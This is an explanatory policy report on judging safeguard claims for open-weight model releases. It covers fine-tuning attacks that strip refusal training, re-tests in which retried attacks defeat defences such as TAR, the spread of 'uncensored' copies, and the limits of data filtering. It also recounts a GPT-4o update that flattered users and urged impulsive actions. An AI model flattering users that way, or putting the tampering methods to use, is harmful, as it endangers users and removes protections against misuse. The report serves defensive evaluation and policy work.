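# How policymakers should weigh claimed safeguards when deciding whether to release model weights

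## What changes when model weights are published

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can watch how people use the model, turn some of them away, and change or withdraw the model later, but it loses those powers over every downloaded copy once it publishes. Developers who publish often argue that the release is acceptable because of safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Policymakers then have to judge how far the safeguards justify the release.

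### Weights, fine-tuning and access

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text through it while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights, until the model predicts the text well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment commissioned by governments, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the resulting weights are a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours of computing time on high-end chips. The finished model fills about 65 gigabytes and runs on one such chip. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

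Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Because it starts from weights that already work, it needs far less data and computing than the original training. People use it to adapt a general model to a minority language, say, or to legal drafting. The procedure works just as well on harmful examples, and this is where the trouble with safeguards begins. Tampering means changing a released model, by fine-tuning or otherwise, to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use the word in roughly this way. (Bengio and colleagues give it another sense, secret interference with a system during its development.)

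Most people use a model without access to its weights. They type into a chat application, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another. The request goes to the company's computers, and only the answer comes back. Some companies also sell fine-tuning this way. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains the model on them and keeps the weights. The company can inspect the examples and refuse the job, but Casper and colleagues note that researchers have managed to tamper with closed models through such services.

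In an open-weight release, the developer lets others download the model weights themselves. This is less than "open source" in the strict sense, which requires the developer to share things like training code and data under terms that let anyone use and modify them. Meta, for example, offers the weights of its Llama models for download, but under a restrictive licence and without the training code.

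Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that the Chinese company Moonshot publishes model weights and can still sell subscriptions and API access to the same models. One model name may therefore refer to both a hosted service with filters and staff and a file of weights with neither. A good safety result for the service need not hold for the file.

### What survives the download

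The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts the available measures into those inside the model, those in the software around it, and those in the developer's procedures. For a release decision, it is more useful to ask what happens to each one after a stranger downloads the weights.

| Safeguard | After download |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Absent, unless the user chooses to run them |
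| Account checks, monitoring, withdrawal of service | Gone, for anyone who runs a private copy |
| Licence terms and usage policies | Still in force, but they bind only people who obey them |
| Refusal training | Present in the weights, where tampering can alter it |
| Absence of hazardous knowledge | Persists until someone supplies the knowledge |

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. Users of a hosted service cannot turn it off, but someone who has downloaded the main model can run it without the filter. Developers sometimes publish filters for others to use, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content against a written policy. The UK AI Security Institute considers such tools worth releasing even though users can trivially disable them, because they reduce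 accidental harm, stop some unsophisticated misuse and give honest companies something to build into their products. They do not stop a capable person who wants a harmful answer. Their benefit also depends on other people's diligence. OpenAI warned that businesses using gpt-oss would in some cases have to add their own safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models.

People who run their own copy of a model don't have to disable account checks and monitoring, because these are part of the hosting service, not the model. A company that hosts a model also collects records of attempted misuse, but nobody has such records for private copies. Casper and colleagues point out that it is hard to trace where open-weight models go and what people do with them. A year without reported misuse after an open release is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a year without reported misuse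 on a monitored service.

Licences give law-abiding companies a rule to follow, and a hosting site can write its own terms of service and take down models that people have modified for harmful purposes. But people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, and hosting sites struggle to find the ones that break their rules. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone planning a mass-casualty attack, who has already accepted much larger legal risks.

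When people call a model "safe", they are usually thinking of refusal training. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and often also to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around the refusals. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. The resulting behaviour is part of the weights, so it still works after download if the user doesn't modify them. But further training can remove it, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that even methods designed to prevent this fail within minutes when the model is trained on a few dozen examples.

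If a developer removes hazardous material from the training data, stripping out the model's refusals won't expose that knowledge, because the model never learned it. Someone tampering with the model has to supply the knowledge, either by training the model on it or by giving it documents to read. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In tests by the UK institute and its partners, this kind of filtering resisted malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training.

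### Why nobody can take a release back

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference that publication makes. On Thursday 24 April, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service places ahead of every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the update was fully reversed about five days after the rollout began.

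Casper and colleagues draw the comparison with the gpt-oss models, which came out that August. They count more than three million downloads a month for the larger one from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up there, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they already had. It could not have used the Sunday-night fix either, because whoever runs an open-weight model writes the system prompt. OpenAI acknowledged at release that determined attackers could fine-tune the models "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access."

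The most important fact in the GPT-4o story seems to be that the tests before launch had gone well. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The fault became clear only once the update was in use. A company can correct a mistake like this in a hosted model within days, but a flaw in published weights lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. Testing before release therefore has to catch problems that could otherwise be fixed afterwards.

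The comparison is imperfect, because most users would be glad to lose sycophancy and many would presumably download a repaired version. The problem is worse with dangerous abilities, because the people most likely to keep the old copy are the ones who want those abilities.

Developers and hosting sites can slow a model's spread after its weights are published. Bengio and colleagues say that removing a model from the major sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, and the UK AI Security Institute adds that a developer can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement, but a motivated person can still get the file from someone who saved it.

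### What open weights are good for, and what people fear

Most of the benefits also come from the loss of central control. Researchers can examine an open-weight model's internals and test it in ways that a hosted service does not permit. Casper and colleagues note that the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Hospitals or law firms can run a model on their own machines, so that sensitive records never go to an outside company. Communities that cannot afford to train a model can adapt an existing one to their language.

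Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter whose signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, makes the business case that open weights increase competition, lower prices and keep customers from becoming locked into one provider. Many of the signatories stand to gain from wide use of open models, but a recent event supports the worry about dependence. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign users' access to two of its hosted models. The models were back by 1 July, after what Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described as a fragile truce. The power to withdraw a hosted model is a safeguard for regulators,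 but it exposes customers to a business risk that they avoid if they have their own copy of the weights.

The main fears concern cyberattacks and biological weapons. In hacking ability, the best models that anyone can download are now only months behind the best closed models, which companies keep behind their own services. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in the institute's hacking tests, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of a closed model from February.

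Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released closed models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. Developers of leading closed models rely heavily on filters and enforcement of their usage rules, which stop working once someone downloads the model. If open-weight models become as capable, they will have to be made safe in some other way.

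People already tamper with open models to do harm. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues.

Informed people disagree about whether open release helps attackers more than defenders. Microsoft and its co-signatories accept that published weights can't be recalled, but they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells access to closed models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes a ban on open-weight models. But it doubts that wide access favours defenders in every field. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes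 years. The case for defenders looks better in software, to optimists and sceptics alike, because the people who find a flaw can often also fix it, though the fix only helps if users install it. Anthropic proposes requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### The decision at issue

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is an example of the safeguard claims that policymakers have to judge. In August 2026 the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wrote on the *GLM-5.3* download page that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the protections Z.ai claimed were systems to screen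 risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

Of the three protections, only the training is in the weights. Screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service and do not apply to private copies. Because of the delay, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. After the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards, though they accepted that defenders could use it too. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the distinction drawn here between the three protections does not rely on their account.

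A list of safeguards like Z.ai's can be accurate and still reveal little about the risk of publishing the weights, because how much each safeguard helps depends on whom the policymaker is worried about. An optional filter offers some protection against a careless user but none against a skilled group. Refusal training protects only to the extent that it is hard to remove, and gaps in the model's knowledge only to the extent that they are hard to fill. Policymakers have to decide how much to rely on each claimed safeguard once strangers hold the weights, and what evidence to require before relying on it.

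## How long built-in safeguards withstand tampering

A model keeps its refusal training when its weights are released, but further training can remove it. Researchers have developed dozens of methods to make removal harder, and a developer who uses one may call the resulting model "tamper-resistant". That label does not specify the safeguard's durability, which is how much tampering the safeguard withstands before it stops working.

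### Why durability needs a budget

A safeguard's durability depends on the attack budget and on what the testers count as failure. The attack budget is the training, data, money and skill that a test allows the person tampering with the model. A safeguard that withstands tampering under one budget can be nearly useless under another.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point to the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A bare claim that a model is tamper-resistant lacks this information about the attacker's skill, tools and time.

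The attacker's budget can greatly change the result. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a defence called Booster on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, scoring the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. Their weaker attack allowed at most 64 training steps (adjustments of the weights), and only 2% of the training examples were harmful. After they tuned Booster against this attack, the attacked model scored 0.07. After the full-strength attack, it scored at least 0.82. A developer could truthfully publish the 0.07, and readers who didn't know the budget would badly misjudge the model.

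A safeguard is durable at budget B if every attack within B leaves a model that is either not harmful or no longer useful. One successful attack therefore refutes a claim of durability, while failed attacks, however many, only support it. A safeguard that is durable at a large budget is also durable at a smaller one, because the large budget covers every attack that the smaller one does, but durability at a small budget does not establish durability at a larger one.

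Researchers usually measure tampering in fine-tuning steps, which are easy to count. But a step takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, and a skilled person achieves more with each step. Step counts also leave out some kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run their own copy may not need to change the weights, because they can manipulate prompts or the model's internal signals with far fewer resources.

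### Harmful and still useful

A model that agrees to every request but writes gibberish is useless to someone planning an attack. Tampering therefore succeeds only if the model becomes harmful and stays useful, and a test has to measure both.

Hossain and colleagues measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that grades answers to harmful requests by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They measure usefulness with a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score. When they dropped this condition and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one Qwen model's accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%. Its harmfulness score was very high, but it might have been little practical help to anyone.

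For each of the 21 open-weight models tested, at least one attack pushed harmfulness above 0.74 even with the condition in place. Five of these models were versions of one Llama model with added defences. Most of the testing covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but trial runs on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine measurements of safety and capability in one number. At regular points during the attack, they multiply the model's safety score by its capability score, then add up the products. A model scores badly if either its safety or its capability collapses. It scores higher if it stays safe for longer, since a model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful.

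### Two families of defence

Fine-tuning works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training examples. An attacker wants a low loss on harmful examples without a high loss on ordinary tasks. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences and sorts them by which of these two aims they hinder.

Twelve of the fifteen defences are called anchoring defences, which make harmful retraining ineffective. Training changes a model's weights to reduce its loss, so one idea is to release the model in a state where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss on harmful data, which slows harmful training. Developers can also train the model to refuse while they disturb its internal signals, so that the refusals survive later disturbances, or scramble the signals that harmful requests produce.

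The other three are self-destruction defences, in which harmful retraining may work but ruins the model. In one, the developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else. Retraining it to answer those requests properly should then damage its general ability to follow instructions. In another, the developer simulates a single step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to produce only an error marker in ordinary conversation.

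### TAR and its re-test

The best-known anchoring defence is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first suppresses some body of hazardous knowledge in a finished model and then rehearses attacks on it. In simplified form, the training minimises

L(θ) + λR(θ′)

where θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after a simulated attack. L is low when the model does well on ordinary material, R is low when the simulated attack has failed to bring the hazardous knowledge back, and λ sets how much R counts. The developer is looking for weights that remain safe after somebody has tampered with them. The rehearsed attacks were 64 steps long.

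TAR did well in its first tests. On multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biological knowledge, the undefended Llama model got 70.5% right and the TAR version got 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR version averaged 35.2%, while four rival methods averaged more than 61%. The current version of the paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps. An earlier version, which Qi and colleagues quote, claimed 5,000 steps and 28 attacks.

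Qi and colleagues then reran three of the original attacks with the original code, five times each, changing only the random element in the training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three failed completely and that the other brought the score back to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the undefended model's score. The published figures fell within the range of the reruns, so they were sound measurements. But an attacker who fails can try again and needs only one success, so the attacker's assumed budget should include retries. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, another anchoring defence, whose original test had contained no randomness.

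The original paper's average over 28 attacks also hid a failure. Twenty of the attacks were variants of one approach on one dataset. Two used a less compute-intensive kind of fine-tuning and largely broke the defence, as Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported, but they hardly changed the average. For a release decision, the worst case matters more than the average, because attackers can choose the method that works.

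TAR also made the model much less useful. Tamirisa and colleagues had noted that a developer could make a model extremely tamper-resistant by overwriting it with noise, and they reported that TAR caused a loss of about ten percentage points on general knowledge. In the re-test, which covered more tasks, accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" When Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models by their combined score, the TAR model came last because it worked so poorly, even though it was safe.

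Qi and colleagues credit both teams with early progress and allow that the methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. But they object that the teams claimed more than their tests supported, which seems to be a common problem. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas the best result under outside testing was several hundred. A year after the re-test, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still called protections for open-weight models immature in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*.

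### Six defences under longer training

In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues tested whether a defence would last if its developers had built it carefully and tested it with retries. They ran the same attack for longer.

They built six of the fifteen defences, covering both families, into four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then fine-tuned each combination of defence and model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples at each of three training intensities, for a total of 72 defended runs. They put the undefended models through the same training for comparison. At 21 points in each run they scored the model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training set, and they measured usefulness with 600 questions from four standard tests.

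In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise on the StrongREJECT scale ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so the mean rise of 0.372 is more informative than the number of runs. That mean is large compared with the score of 0.528 that undefended Llama 3.1 reached after the heaviest training, which was three passes through the data. The six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, so by then it made almost no difference which defence the developer had chosen, or whether there was one.

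Results elsewhere were less uniform. The table shows four runs at the highest training intensity.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Usefulness, from release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
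| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attack on the Vaccine model succeeded completely, making the model both more harmful and more useful. With CTRAP, a self-destruction defence, the model lost some ability, but probably not enough to make it useless to an attacker. VAA on Qwen3 came closer to a successful defence. The attack left that model moderately harmful and scoring roughly at chance, although VAA is an anchoring method and was not designed to cause collapse.

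Only VAA on Zephyr kept harmfulness low throughout, and it did so at all three intensities. But the defended model's usefulness score was much lower from the start, at 0.425 compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the defense would survive a longer attack, because their attack was limited to three passes through 9,000 examples.

The study has other limits. The team ran each test once, with one dataset, and adapted one of the defences from a different purpose. They did not test any defences that rely mainly on scrambling the model's internal signals. On the other hand, the attack was mild. It used the same settings against each defence and did not exploit any defence's particular weaknesses, though a real attacker could.

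Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to the order in which the two sides act. The developer has to commit to a defence before release, and the attacker then studies the weights and decides how long to train. Training the defence for longer doesn't solve this, because the attacker still chooses afterwards. Each of the fifteen defences also depends on the attacker staying within some limit, such as making only small changes to the model or training for no more steps than the developer simulated, and no one can enforce those limits once the weights are public.

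This gives policymakers a practical test, which the same team borrows from older research on attacks against machine learning. The test is whether the attack does better as the attacker's effort increases. If harmfulness is still rising when the testers' budget runs out, the result gives little indication of how much tampering the safeguard can withstand.

### What one shared copy does

We have so far assumed that the attacker is a single person with a budget. The people who would misuse a model vary, and most could not carry out even a simple fine-tuning attack. But a safeguard would not necessarily stop everyone who lacks the skill to remove it.

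Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if it had no refusals, but only ten of them can remove the refusals. If those ten keep their work private, the safeguard stops the other 990. If one of them puts a modified copy online, the other 990 don't need to know how to fine-tune a model. They only need to find the file and run it, which is about as hard as running the original. The safeguard may then stop hardly anyone, even though it is still as hard to remove from the original model as before.

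If k people can remove a model's safeguards and each independently shares the modified model with probability s, the chance of at least one public copy is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With ten such people and a 10% chance for each, that is 65%. The chance falls to 41% if only five people can remove the safeguards, and to 10% if only one can. The count k should also include people who don't intend misuse, because a hobbyist who finds refusals annoying can supply the copy too.

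10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original releases of models stripped of their safeguards on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, from at least 1,055 publishers. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, usually in compressed form so that it would run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the people who stripped models also redistributed them, so the two groups are mostly separate. When a hosting site deletes the original, the copies under other accounts remain. After a tool automated most of the work in late 2025, the number of new stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

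Demand is harder to measure. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how cybercriminals use such models, found 11,598 models without effective refusals on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few very popular models raise that average, including one with 20 million downloads, and download counts don't show how many people used the models or how many of those people were criminals. 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier without human checks, which may explain part of the gap between the two counts. Both studies still fit the example's assumption that a few people strip safeguards from models and many use the results.

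The example leaves out some obstacles. Not all of the 990 will look for a stripped copy, and the largest models need expensive hardware, though 10a Labs found a company that sells access to stripped models as a service. Hosting sites could also limit the supply somewhat by acting against a few accounts, since three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies. The example also fits some safeguards better than others. General refusals irritate many ordinary users, so many people volunteer to remove them. Fewer people would bother to restore missing knowledge about pathogens, and someone who did it to build a weapon would have good reason to keep quiet. That last point is an inference that nobody seems to have tested.

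### Whether higher costs deter or delay

Defenders of these methods can accept all of this and still argue that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. If tampering takes more work, some people will give up and others will need longer, which gives the rest of society time to prepare. Casper and colleagues likewise write that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

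Every burglar has to pick the lock again, but once one person has stripped a model's safeguards and shared the copy, others can download it without repeating the work. A more durable safeguard can therefore deter the 990 only indirectly, by making it less likely that anyone produces and shares a first copy. To do that, it has to be hard enough to remove that nearly everyone who might share a copy is put off.

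*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimates that the most durable safeguard it considers, training-data filtering in a model of about 7 billion parameters, withstood about $200 worth of fine-tuning. The cost of removing a safeguard also falls over time. For that cost to stay above an attacker's budget for t years, it must start at no less than the budget multiplied by rᵗ, where r is the factor by which computing gets cheaper each year. If only hardware improves, r is about 1.4, and a safeguard that should still cost $10,000 to remove in three years must cost about $27,000 to remove today, far more than the $200 in the post's estimate. If better training methods also keep cutting costs, r is about 4.2 and the figure rises to around $700,000.

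The higher figure is shaky because it is based on how fast the cost of training models from scratch has fallen, and the cost of undoing a safeguard may not fall at the same rate. No one knows how the cost of removal grows with the size of the model, which could help defenders if it grows quickly. Even on the lower figure, safeguards would have to become more than a hundred times as expensive to remove. And $10,000 would do little to deter the people who matter most here, since a group that can pay for laboratory work on a biological weapon can also afford that.

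Delay would be valuable if it lasted long enough for defenders to use it. But in most of the defended runs by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the training data, as it did in the undefended model, so the defenses caused hardly any delay. A delay also ends for everyone once one good copy without the safeguards is public, so the relevant figure is the time the fastest capable person needs, not the average attacker's time.

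The case for built-in safeguards is stronger when users are not trying very hard to get around them. Someone acting on impulse may meet a refusal and drop the idea without searching for a copy with the safeguards removed. Other users are honest but accidentally weaken a model's refusals when they fine-tune it for ordinary work. Hossain and colleagues found that one defence, CRL, reduced average harmfulness after such harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26. Under deliberate attack, average harmfulness was 0.85 with or without the defence.

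## Safeguards that keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge

Training-data filtering removes hazardous material before training so that the model never learns it. The defences in the previous section try to stop people from getting at knowledge of pathogens or weapons, a lot of which the model may already have learned.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Two models may both fail to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but for different reasons. One learned the method from scientific papers and was then trained to refuse, while the other never saw the papers. Ordinary safety tests may score them the same. But fine-tuning can remove the first model's refusals using examples that contain no virology, whereas someone would have to teach the second model virology before it could answer.

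In unlearning, the developer tries to erase a body of knowledge from a finished model. A common method, RMU, trains the model to produce random internal signals when it reads hazardous text and to process other text as before. The model then does badly on the hazardous topic even if it never refuses, so the knowledge seems to be gone, but much of it is usually still in the weights.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared two small models trained on Wikipedia, one that had unlearned biology and one that was never trained on the articles labelled as biology. They retrained each on biology text until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on all the articles. The model that had unlearned biology needed 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this text, while the other needed 85 million.

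In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on general Wikipedia text. Some of the models had learned hazardous biology, and the team had then scrambled the internal signals it produced. Even harmless fine-tuning quickly undid this defence. The models that had never learned the material did not improve at it. General Wikipedia articles could hardly have taught the first group much about biological threats, so those models must have retained the knowledge.

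### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues automated the filtering because nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents. First, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training set, stayed in without further checks. The team then ran a small AI classifier on the rest and removed those it flagged as hazardous. Both steps together used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms.

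They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tested biological knowledge with questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. In one format, the model picked from four answers shown together. In the other, it rated each answer separately, which makes it harder to guess by comparing answers. Random guessing scores about 25% in both formats.

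| Model | Biothreat questions, four choices shown | Biothreat questions, answers rated separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering brought the scores down to chance in the second format but not in the first, so the models may have kept some relevant knowledge. General ability hardly changed. The small gain in the last row is probably not due to filtering, since results vary somewhat between training runs.

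The team then tried to teach the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. This training went through the collection twice, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it better than models with defences added after training.

The models tested were weak by current standards. Even the unfiltered one got fewer than half the questions right, and none had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. A leading model reasons much better and might work out some of what a filter removed, but nobody has published a comparable test on one.

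### What "ten times" measures

The tenfold advantage that the UK AI Security Institute reports for filtering comes from this research, in which the institute took part. Filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of tampering, more than ten times the several hundred that earlier defences withstood. The figure doesn't measure how much less dangerous a filtered model is, or how many fewer people could misuse it. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk that covered this research, Casper called the result a proof of concept.

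Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found different ratios when they removed medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, undoing the filtering of whole documents, the method O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning. Undoing the removal of just the medical words and passages took 13 times as many. The finer method also made refusals easier to add. The document-filtered model, when trained to refuse medical questions, refused ordinary ones almost as often.

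The absolute amounts of data needed to undo filtering vary even more. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough in a model of about a billion parameters.

| Study | Removed topic and model size | Fine-tuning on the removed topic | Measure of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biothreats, 6.9 billion | Still resistant at 305 million tokens | Answering test questions |
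| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, 254 million | Undone by 85 to 92 million tokens | Predicting Wikipedia articles |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, 1 billion | Undone by 0.10 million tokens | Predicting medical papers |

Differences in how recovery was measured probably explain much of the gap. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their style and vocabulary, long before it can answer a hard question about disease. A policymaker therefore can't infer much about one row from the ratio in another, and a claim that filtering is durable needs to state how recovery was measured as well as the budget.

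Glarou and Jaggi also tested a stronger method. They filtered the data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This method caused little loss of general ability, and undoing it took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about twenty times as many as undoing filtering alone. The improvement is promising, but 2.09 million tokens is still a very small amount of fine-tuning.

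### Partial filtering in gpt-oss

OpenAI's filtering of the gpt-oss training data had much less effect. The company reused a filter from GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in this way. After both models were trained to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

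Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering and suggest that whether filtering works may depend on the details. Halving a dataset probably leaves most facts in place, because important ones appear in many documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. Both developers could truthfully say that they had filtered hazardous biology from the training data, so policymakers should give no weight to that statement alone.

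Wallace and colleagues also drew a more hopeful conclusion. If the extra biology data gave o4-mini no visible advantage, an attacker who trains gpt-oss on more biology text may not gain much quickly either. But that also means the filter had removed little of value.

### Documents and search tools

O'Brien and colleagues also tested supplying the missing information in the prompt, using 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the abstract came with the question. When the researchers also scrambled a filtered model's internal signals after training, it failed even with the abstract in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

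The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available but acknowledges this gap. A search tool can supply the text automatically. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse the web for their biology tests because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on such tests.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This is convincing for facts that anyone can look up and understand, but less so when a novice has found a technical paper and needs help to follow it, adapt it or work out why an experiment failed. Filtering removes facts about a topic but leaves the model's general ability to read and explain.

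### The price of teaching it back

The Effective Altruism Forum post on tamper resistance estimated that the fine-tuning that filtering withstood would cost about $200. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put one 10,000-step run at about $50 of rented computing. They conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, but this goes beyond the original result, in which the filtered models still resisted fine-tuning at that budget. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, since a run ten times as long would cost about $500, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to do 100 steps can almost certainly do many more.

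They expect the data to be the harder part. The research collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and material for a real weapon might be harder to assemble because it takes rare expertise. This seems to be the best argument for filtering. But nobody has measured how good the data must be for the attack to work, and some hazardous data is already public and well organised.

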